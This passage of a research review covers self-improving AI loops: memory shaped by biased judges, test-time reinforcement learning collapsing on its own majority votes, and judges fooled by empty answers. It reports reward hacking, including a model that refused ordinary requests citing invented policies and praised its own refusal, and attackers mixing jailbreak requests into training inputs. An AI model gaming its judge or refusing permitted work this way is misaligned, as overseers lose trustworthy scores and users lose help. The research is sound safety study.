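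More memory doesn't always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues also let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models, and malicious commands hidden in web pages succeeded less often against all four. The largest drop was from 53% to 33%. Of the network's 100 most popular posts, 34 were about safety awareness, so the agents had been reading a good deal of security advice. The test used only 30 attacks, so some of the smaller changes amount to a single case.

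### Changing only the judge

*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to isolating the judge's influence on memory. An agent wrote four answers to each question, and a judge chose which one to store. The judge favoured long answers in one version of the experiment and was unbiased in the other. A second agent then answered new questions using one of the two resulting memories. Because both memories came from the same questions and selection procedure, any consistent difference in the second agent's answers points to the judge's bias.

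With an older DeepSeek model, the bias carried over, and Liu detected it even when only 20% of the memories came from the biased judge. Having a language model merge and summarise the memories reduced the effect by 84%. With a newer DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the measured effect was zero. A bias toward answers that cite authorities did not carry over in any of 15 controlled runs.

These zeros are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The comparison between models used only six test questions and one run of Claude. A result of exactly zero could also mean that the newer models did not use the memories, in which case good memories would not help them either.

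In the database experiment by Asadolahi and colleagues, by contrast, correcting the agent's inflated grades improved its results, so the scoring errors had made them worse. The two studies suggest that a judge's mistakes can do harm through memory, but how much harm depends heavily on the model and the kind of mistake. Neither study tests safety, where the larger effects have appeared.

### Checking and storing less

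In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable skills. The researchers cleared the conversation after each task but kept the skills, so they could trace harm in a later session to something the agent had saved. In all 21 combinations of agent and learning method, the agent wrote unsafe procedures into its skills after completing an unsafe task. In 15 of them, the harm recurred during a later, harmless task.

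Mao and colleagues then checked each skill twice, once when the agent wrote it and again when the agent retrieved it for a later task. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, and performance on harmless tasks during learning changed by no more than 0.4 points. This result is far better than that of the cautionary prompts, though the tests were different.

Another option is to stop saving lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error can persist after the record it came from is deleted. Suppose the council's assistant concludes from one badly graded report that it should always give losses to the nearest litre. Deleting the report leaves the rule in place. The assistant keeps writing reports that follow the rule, and later derives the same rule from those reports.

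The alternative design keeps only a record of what the agent did and the outcome, and uses it to produce new guidance for each task. Among the memory designs compared, this one had the highest overall success on unseen tasks and used the fewest model calls on average. The approach depends on the recorded outcomes being right. If the record contains an inflated 9 out of 10 from the judge, the agent can draw the same wrong lesson each time it uses that record.

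## Experiments in which the weights change at test time

Changes to a model's weights are much harder to inspect and undo than changes to an agent's stored notes. An operator can restore an earlier copy of the model, but that also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

Most of the experiments below use TTRL, in which the judge is a vote among the model's own answers, or a variation on it.

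### How TTRL works

TTRL rewards each solution that matches the pseudo-label, the most frequent of the model's 64 answers to a question. Zuo and colleagues use only 32 of the solutions for each weight update, which saves computation, and adjust their rewards for the group's average and spread. When training returns to the question, the updated model generates 64 new answers, so the pseudo-label can change.

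If 24 of the 32 solutions match the pseudo-label, each of those gets an adjusted score of about +0.6, and each of the others gets −1.7. If only 8 match, each of those gets +1.7. Training therefore reinforces each matching solution more strongly when the pseudo-label won with fewer votes.

Zuo and colleagues made ten training passes over the 500 problems of MATH-500, 30 over the 83 problems of AMC (an easier competition than AIME), and 80 over the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training.

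| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Across 12 models, scores fell in only 2 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so the model wasn't just memorising answers.

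Some of these gains probably have little to do with mathematics. In a later TTRL run by Liao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 7.7% to 63.2% on MATH-500. A model not trained to follow instructions often puts its answer in the wrong format or runs past the length limit, and either way the answer is marked wrong. Research cited by He and colleagues traces the early gains from such rewards to learning the right format. Learning the format does help users, but it is a one-time gain.

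Much of the remaining gain comes from training the model to achieve with one answer what it could already achieve by voting over many. Liao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before TTRL, vote over 16 answers per question, which scored 19.2% on AIME 2024, 49.4% on AMC and 65.0% on MATH-500. A single answer from the TTRL-trained model scored 15.8%, 48.9% and 73.0%. The trained model did slightly worse than voting on AIME and AMC, though it used only about a thirty-seventh as much text per question. It did clearly better on MATH-500, which fits the idea that practice on one problem helps with others.

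### Longer training on more questions

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with true answers. Early in training, the model trained on votes matched or beat the one trained on true answers on all three test benchmarks. After that, agreement among the vote-trained model's rollouts kept rising while its rewards became less accurate and its test scores fell.

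To see whether better settings would prevent this, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, the number of examples per weight update, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The convergence theorem explains why agreement keeps rising, but not why the worst runs collapse so completely. If every question settled on its first majority answer, final accuracy on the training questions would match that of the original vote. But in some runs the share of correct rewards fell almost to zero, so questions whose majority answer was right must have switched to a wrong one, most likely because updates for other questions changed the same weights.

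Models differed greatly in how long they lasted before collapsing. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200, while another Qwen model, already trained on worked solutions, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. He et al. propose using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of which models are worth training on true answers. In a deliberately fast version of the test, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer gained more from ordinary training. An operator needs true answers to run the test, although the researchers describe it as needing none, because a model counts as collapsed when fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct.

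### Three ways to fail

He and colleagues compared five rewards that a model can calculate from its own outputs. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded slowly, and neither collapsed during the first pass through the data. Majority voting scores only the final answer, so the model can't raise its reward just by changing its wording.

Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to the very short answers described earlier. If a model gives each word a probability of 0.9, the total probability is 0.35 for a 10-word answer and 0.00003 for a 100-word answer, so the easiest way for the model to increase its reward is to leave out the reasoning.

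The other two rewards, which measure average uncertainty per word, led to repetition. Suppose a 100-word answer has an average uncertainty of 0.5. Adding 300 words that repeat an earlier sentence, with an uncertainty of 0.02 each, brings the average down to 0.14 without changing what the answer says.

He and colleagues suggest that averaging over words would probably remove the preference for short answers. But one of their two uncertainty rewards is already such an average, and it produced the repetition, so averaging seems to replace a preference for short answers with repetitive ones.

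### Following each problem

An average score can rise while a model gets worse at some questions. He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, using one of the uncertainty rewards. Its most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already gave.

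*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked whole benchmarks in this way while three models trained with TTRL. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025 together, the models reliably solved 44.5% of the problems throughout training. They got worse at 21.6% and learned 0.7%, so degraded problems outnumbered learned ones by 31 to 1.

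The definitions make this ratio look worse than it is. A problem counts as "degraded" if the share of right answers starts at 50% or more and later falls by more than 20 points. A fall from 90% to 65% qualifies, although a vote would still give the right answer. To count as "learned", a problem must rise from below 15% to at least 50%. A rise from 30% to 95% counts as "marginal stable", the same label as no change.

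About 343 of the 1,590 cases (three models on 530 problems each) degraded, and 269 of those came from Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500. The table shows how much the three models differed on that benchmark.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

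Qwen3-4B gained 36 points, although only two problems counted as learned. Most of the gain must have come from problems it already solved some of the time, or from before the third checkpoint, where the "before" measurement ends. Lin and colleagues attribute its low rate of damage to the 74.4% of problems it already solved reliably, where voting could only reinforce the right answers.

The Llama figures are inconsistent. Accuracy fell by an average of 63 points on the 53.8% of problems where it degraded, so its final average on those problems was at most 37%. Another 36.4% of problems started below 15% accuracy and on average did not improve. Even if the model had solved every remaining problem every time, its overall accuracy would have been only about 35%, well below the reported 52.1%. Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps the reported score comes from an earlier and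 better checkpoint, or the two measurements used different samples of answers.

Other runs with the same model and benchmark ended with better results. Zuo and colleagues reached 61.6% after ten passes. In their paper on majority votes, Wang and colleagues reached 57.4% with TTRL at the final checkpoint, after 40 passes. They also describe a run in which the trained model still solved about 90% of the problems the original vote got right, but they don't say whether it used plain TTRL or their own method. The loss of correct answers is therefore probably real, but Lin and colleagues' 53.8% may not be a reliable measure of its size.

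### The flip rate

Lin and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the true answers. Their *flip rate* is the share of recent steps at which a question's majority answer changed. Suppose the council's assistant votes on the March water loss six times and gets 1,200, 1,200, 1,900, 1,200, 1,200 and 1,200. The answer changed at two of the five transitions, so the flip rate is 0.4.

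In the Llama run on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while flip rates were high and only 3.3% after the rates collapsed. Lin and colleagues call the early period the "extinction window" because correct answers still compete during it and rarely recover afterward. However, a low flip rate doesn't show whether the model settled on a right or wrong answer, because the rate falls in both cases.

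Their method, TTRL-Guard, intervenes in three ways:

- It reduces the reward for a question whose majority answer keeps changing.
- During this unstable period, it gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
- If a question was once contested and now has a steady majority, it skips most of the updates on that question.

TTRL-Guard reduced the share of MATH-500 problems on which Llama got worse, including milder declines, from 60.2% to 28.0%. Llama scored 57.3% with TTRL-Guard, compared with 52.1% with plain TTRL. Averaged over four benchmarks, the three models gained 2.1 to 5.1 points over TTRL. The most prominent result is a 54% relative improvement for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, from 15.6% to 24.1%. The benchmark has 30 problems, so this is a gain of two or three problems.

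The method helps most when a model starts out solving 30–70% of the questions. Lin and colleagues warn that settings chosen for one dataset can do harm on another. An operator without the correct answers to check against would have trouble finding the right settings.

### Whether small sets are safe

He et al. call test-time training on small, specialised sets a safe use of voting. They trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on subsets of different sizes for 600 steps each. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but always collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 40 AMC problems also raised its scores on AMC and AIME 2024 without a later fall. This is probably because training on a few questions changes the model only slightly. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

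Lin and colleagues, by contrast, report hidden damage on benchmarks of 30 to 500 problems. The two sets of experiments differ in almost every way.

| | He and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B |
| Questions | 32, 40 and 128 in the stable runs | 30, 83 and 500 |
| Length | 600 steps of 32 questions in the subset test | 30 to 60 passes, or about 1,900 steps of 8 questions on MATH-500 |
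| Rollouts per question in each update | 8 | 32 |
| Measure of harm | Average accuracy, including on other benchmarks | Accuracy on each training question |

The size of the set explains part of the disagreement. MATH-500 has almost as many problems as the smallest set on which He and colleagues saw collapse. Lin and colleagues also used 32 rollouts per question and very small batches for each weight update, both of which He and colleagues had found to speed up collapse. Llama degraded much less on the smaller sets, on 10 of 83 AMC problems and one of 30 AIME 2024 problems. It never learned to solve most of those problems, so fewer could degrade. Of the problems it got right at least once, 27% degraded on AMC and 85% on MATH-500.

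The choice of measure matters at least as much. In one test, He and colleagues trained on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong on almost all of them. Scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose, which they count as a success. But after 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32 training problems. Lin and colleagues' measure would also show little damage from this run, because the model had few correct answers to lose. Even so, someone who asked one of those 32 questions would get a wrong answer, with more confidence than before.

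Results from Wang and colleagues count against a general rule that small sets are safe. In their tests, TTRL collapsed on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 with both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. In the Qwen run, agreement among the rollouts approached 100% while almost every pseudo-label was wrong. Both models started below 1% accuracy, so they had almost none to lose on that benchmark. The tests don't show whether the models became worse at anything else.

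A fair comparison would train the same model on random sets of, for example, 32, 128 and 500 problems, once with the number of passes matched and once with the number of weight updates matched. It would track every training question and some questions the model never trained on. It should repeat this with a weak Llama model and a strong Qwen model, because they differ so much in how easily they collapse. On present evidence, a small set mainly protects the model's abilities outside the set. It gives less protection to the answers to questions in the set, which are the questions users ask in a deployed system.

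### Better votes

Liao and colleagues gave extra votes to rollouts that passed a program's check. This method beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% instead of 15.8%. Several of the gains are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but improvement in all 15 combinations is unlikely to be luck.

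The checker was right about only 73% of that model's rollouts, so counting each rollout that passed as five votes worked better than discarding every rollout that failed. A separate, small coding model wrote the programs. When the trained model wrote its own instead, the results were almost the same for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept less than a fifth of the gain.

The benefit was clearest on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A small model solved 52.1% of them before training, 48.6% after TTRL, and 78.5% when the votes were weighted by a logic solver's checks. Each puzzle contains everything the solver needs to test an answer, so its check comes close to ground truth.

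*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights each vote by the model's confidence in the steps of its solution. It also divides the rollouts into subgroups and estimates a pseudo-label for each, so that more than one answer can earn a reward. This method, SCOPE, raised four models' average scores by 1.8 to 4.4 points over TTRL. It did worse in one of 16 comparisons, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.7% on MATH-500, compared with 62.9% under TTRL.

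In their own tests with Llama-3.2-3B, Lin and colleagues found that SCOPE scored higher than TTRL-Guard on MATH-500, 61.7% to 57.3%. They attribute the difference to sharpening on problems the model could already solve. That is still an improvement for a user who wants right answers. But confidence comes from the same model as the votes, so it can't expose mistakes the model makes confidently.

Another approach, *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), has the model paraphrase each question, then trains it partly on votes pooled over all versions of the question. Qwen3-4B averaged 61.5% on four benchmarks with this method, up from 54.0% with TTRL. Pooling should help when a mistake depends on the wording. But the model is given the pseudo-label when it writes the paraphrases, so a wrong pseudo-label could influence the new questions.

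Two other proposals change what counts as a label. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a method that accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and marks some answers as wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against reducing dozens of rollouts to a single answer because this throws away correct minority answers.

### More cautious updates

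PC-Dr.DPO, the method in Wang and colleagues' paper on majority votes, leaves the judge mostly as it is and adjusts how strongly its verdicts affect the model. It pairs a rollout that matches the pseudo-label with one that doesn't and trains the model to prefer the match. When the majority is weak, the method gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks that way. Training on those pairs changes the model little, so an unreliable vote has less effect.

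The method also saves the model's solutions the first time every rollout agrees on an answer. If a later vote gives a different answer, the model trains on the saved solutions instead. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, this raised the final score from 56.3% to 58.4%. The saved answer may be wrong, in which case the safeguard trains the model on incorrect solutions.

Wang and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and scored the final checkpoint. This imitates deployment better than picking the best checkpoint, because an operator doesn't know when performance will start to decline. PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 cases, though in two of those cases all four methods collapsed. The results also show how often each method left a model worse off than no training.

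| Method | What it rewards | Collapsed or ended below the starting score |
|---|---|---|
| RENT | Low uncertainty per word | 23 of 30 |
| Co-Reward | Agreement across rephrased questions | 8 of 30 |
| TTRL | The majority answer | 7 of 30 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | The majority answer, with cautious updates | 3 of 30 |

Two of TTRL's seven failures were the collapses on AIME 2025, two were losses of less than a point on GPQA, and three were on a set of 1,351 mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On that set, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 39.5% to 10.9% with TTRL but rose to 45.3% with PC-Dr.DPO, while Qwen2.5-7B improved with both methods. Cautious updates seem to help most where plain voting would have lowered accuracy sharply.

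### When the reward is a measurement

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model on the problem it has to solve, but bases the reward on a measured result instead of a vote. The reward for a graphics chip program depends on how fast it runs, and the reward for a mathematical inequality depends on how tight a bound the solution proves. Solutions that fail a validity check receive no reward.

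TTT-Discover makes 512 attempts at a problem, updates the model's weights, and repeats this 50 times. Many attempts start from a good earlier solution. A run costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters. TTT-Discover improved on the best results then known for most of the problems it attempted.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
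|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| Program for an H100 chip (lower is better) | 1,371 µs | none reported | 1,161 µs |
| AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | none reported | 0.71 |

These rewards don't depend on how many attempts give the same answer. If 511 attempts produce the same slow program and one produces a fast one, the fast one gets the highest reward, whereas it would have been scored as wrong under majority voting. The operator also keeps only the best solution, so the model can be discarded if it has become worse at everything else by the end of the run.

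TTT-Discover is designed to favour the highest-scoring attempts. It weights each attempt by e^(β × reward), so a larger β gives the best attempts a greater share of the weight. With β = 2 and rewards of 1, 1 and 2, the best attempt gets 79% of the weight. This makes sense when a higher reward reliably means a better solution. With a learned judge, it would concentrate training on the outputs that the judge is most likely to have overrated.

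The measurements differ in how closely they match what people want. A valid bound in the overlap problem is a mathematical fact. A program's speed matters only if its outputs are correct, so that result depends on the validity checks. A better noise-removal score means a smaller error on the chosen data, but biologists would still have to test whether it leads to better conclusions.

### Tasks without a single answer

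None of the voting experiments trains a model on work like the water report, where two good answers can have almost no sentences in common. He and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which a model grades its own general writing. Their closest test to a language-model judge is the one described earlier, in which a model checks its own Countdown solutions.

In that test, an instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from above 60% to above 80% with either wording of the checking prompt. That is encouraging, but checking a sum is much easier than judging whether a report gives a council an accurate understanding of its pipes. The questions also came from a fixed set, and nobody was adding misleading ones to influence the training.

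The rubric-based experiments described earlier are more relevant to such work, although they concern ordinary training. In those experiments, a weaker judge's scores rose more than a reference panel's. An assistant that trained on its judge's grades after release could go wrong in the same way, but there would be no panel to reveal the problem.

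## Experiments on the weaknesses of judges and on attackers who feed the loop

How far such an assistant goes wrong depends on which mistakes its judge makes and whether training leads the assistant to exploit them. In most of the studies below, researchers train a model before release, when they can plant a flaw in the judge, let training run and compare the judge's scores with a better measure.

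### Empty answers that pass

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, saw the question and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the model's response was correct. The model being trained stopped solving problems. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), often just a phrase announcing that a solution would follow, and the judge kept marking them correct.

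Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten empty responses, some of them a single punctuation mark, to questions from five benchmarks. The responses contain no answers, so a sound judge would accept none of them.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted on average | Highest rate for any response and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
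| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges are old now, but how the flaw went unnoticed still matters. On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against GPT-4o's 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An operator who chose a judge by that test would not have found out how it scored empty responses.

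Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped a great deal in mathematics, but less consistently in general reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B went from accepting 87.6% of empty responses to accepting none. Perhaps the judge had been working out the answer itself and crediting the response with it. On the two general reasoning benchmarks, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. The council couldn't use this fix because its judge has no correct report to compare with and needs the request, which states what the report is for.

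### Errors that training can find

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checks and judges and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, because they give the model nothing to repeat. In one study, reversing the reward on 40% of questions left a Qwen model at 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors, although a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. Consistent errors can do more damage because the model can learn to repeat whatever is wrongly rewarded. In another study, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing one particular word cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

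Language-model judges have many consistent preferences, including for long answers, flattery, claims of correctness, and particular wording or layout (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). Process reward models have this weakness too. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, 43% of the reward a model had gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased its solutions.

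A judge can also share the mistakes of the model it grades, such as the assumption that every water meter records litres. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that put the trained model's own wrong answers into the answer key. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong in this way, and by 9.8 points when all of it was. A standard correction for noisy rewards failed even when it was given the true error rates, because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

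### Predicting which loophole a model finds

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and training usually exploits one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which, using a quantity they call *exposure*:

exposure = responses per update × how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose the council's judge accepts a fake citation 90% of the time, but the assistant writes one in only 1 of 10,000 drafts. The judge accepts an invented figure 30% of the time, but 5% of drafts contain one. With 256 drafts per update, a fake citation is rewarded about once in 43 updates, while invented figures are rewarded nearly four times per update. Exposure therefore predicts that training will amplify invented figures first, even though the judge is better at catching them.

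To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues planted 14 known patterns of empty or deceptive answers in the fine-tuning data of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They measured each pattern's exposure, then trained the model on mathematics problems against seven judges. The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate from the judge in 6 of these runs, and was the one the model produced most often in 2. In ten further runs, the researchers recorded their predictions before training and were right about the pattern nine times.

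A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. A judge specially trained to check answers was right 97.9% of the time on ordinary answers, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The judge it was built from was right 93.3% of the time and was exploited in only one run of three.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. As in TTRL, a reward counts for more when few other attempts at the same problem earn one. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and almost two-thirds of responses to easy ones, so training reinforced an accepted trick about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones. This suggests that the risk is greatest on tasks a deployed assistant can't yet do.

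The method can rank only loopholes that someone has already listed. Lyu and colleagues also showed it working on a model they had deliberately made prone to those loopholes. Before they planted the patterns, only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns, and three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 updates.

### Biases that accompany good work

When a real judge has several biases, it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang and colleagues therefore added one known bias at a time. One copy of a model graded each output against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second copy added half a point whenever it detected a chosen feature. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B under eight combinations of task and bias.

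The table shows the six in which hacking began. The odds ratio comes from the first 60 training steps, before any hacking. It is above 1 if successful outputs were more likely than unsuccessful ones to contain the feature.

| Task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Friendly closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
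| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that often accompanied good answers were found early, probably because ordinary learning made them more common before the bonus did. But six runs are too few to establish a rule, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how common a feature is initially. Hacking never began in the other two combinations. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare, which fits the idea of exposure.

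Once discovered, a bias spread faster the more easily the model could produce the feature. The fixed layout spread slowest, and Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly. A bias toward exact-looking figures in a water report would be a concern because careful reports usually contain such figures and any language model can write them.

The model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the score to 36.1, while the same training without the bias raised it to 47.4.

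### A correct judge with an incomplete rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, discussed earlier for its comparison of a weak and a strong judge, also reports the kinds of mistakes the judges made. They gave credit when an answer met a criterion only in part, implied a claim without stating it, or merely addressed a related topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge apparently makes fewer of the same mistakes, so one judge may not catch what another misses.

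Applying the rubric correctly did not guarantee better answers either. When the reference panel of three frontier models used the rubric, it preferred the model trained on medical questions with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a water report should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead. The study doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline, and no people compared the answers, but adding more required contents to the rubrics seems unlikely to fix the problem.

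### Quality or persuasion

A judge that reasons before grading might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold scorer. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict its grades. Non-reasoning judges learned to give the grade directly, while reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold scorer's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three small models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

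Scores from non-reasoning judges rose almost to the maximum, while the gold scores eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score. Neither a KL penalty nor giving the judge rubrics written by the gold scorer prevented the fall.

With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found that it was refusing ordinary requests, even though such experiments would usually count its rising scores as success. Asked for a short essay on good habits, the model cited a usage policy that it had invented to fit the request, and added a note praising its own refusal. It did this consistently in the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. Several attempts to counter the trick by adding warnings to the gold scorer's instructions failed.

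The persuasion also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 judging the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, the model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A second version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. That version did write answers, but it surrounded them with invented requirements, and GPT-4.1 tended to apply those requirements to the rival answer too. Some of its score may reflect real quality, but nobody measured how much.

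GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the transfer test doesn't show that a judge from another company would be fooled. The two Qwen models trained in the same way did worse on the benchmark than the Llama model.

Agreement with the gold scorer on a fixed test set would not have predicted these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the smaller reasoning judge 85.9, yet they led to opposite results. The difference depended on whether the judge had been trained to copy the gold scorer's reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without that step produced ordinary hacking, with falling gold scores. Copying the reasoning probably also copied the gold scorer's blind spots, so tricks that worked on the small judge also worked on the gold scorer. An operator who distils a cheap judge from an expensive one, then uses the expensive one to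 audit the loop, could be misled in the same way.

### What should carry over to loops in use

The weaknesses of the judges should carry over most directly. A judge that accepts an empty answer in training will also accept one when it picks among drafts or grades a memory, though how often it receives one will differ. At the natural rate Lyu and colleagues measured, about 1 response in 9,200, one of their 14 patterns would appear in roughly 0.7% of requests with 64 drafts each. A loop that updates weights can make the pattern more common over time, whereas best-of-n can't.

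It is harder to predict how soon a live loop would find a flaw. In the main runs, Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation take hold after a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. At the natural rate, ten million live attempts would produce about 1,100 responses containing such a pattern. That might be enough if the judge accepted most of them. But the rewards would be spread over months, so other updates might cancel their effect. None of these experiments tests which would happen. The step counts surely depend on the learning rate, the task and the size of the planted bias. Still, the reasoning-judge experiment shows that a short trial can miss the problem, because a loop can look healthy for hundreds of updates before it finds a way to exploit the judge.

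The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model and most used mathematics tasks. They found no training studies of judges for long agent tasks, where many deployed loops would operate.

Flattery and confident wording don't sway the vote in TTRL, but the method is still vulnerable because it learns from whatever questions arrive.

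### Outsiders who supply the inputs

When a model trains on its users' requests, a malicious user can change the answers that everyone else receives. The attacker only has to send requests and needs no access to the weights or the judge. If each update uses eight requests, someone who writes 1% of all requests will have at least one in about 8% of the updates.

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues tested a much heavier attack in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They ran TTRL on five small models, using the AMC mathematics problems mixed with harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals. About 38% of the inputs were harmful. The table shows the percentage of similar harmful requests, held out from training, that each model complied with before and after TTRL.

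| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Prompts tuned against Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

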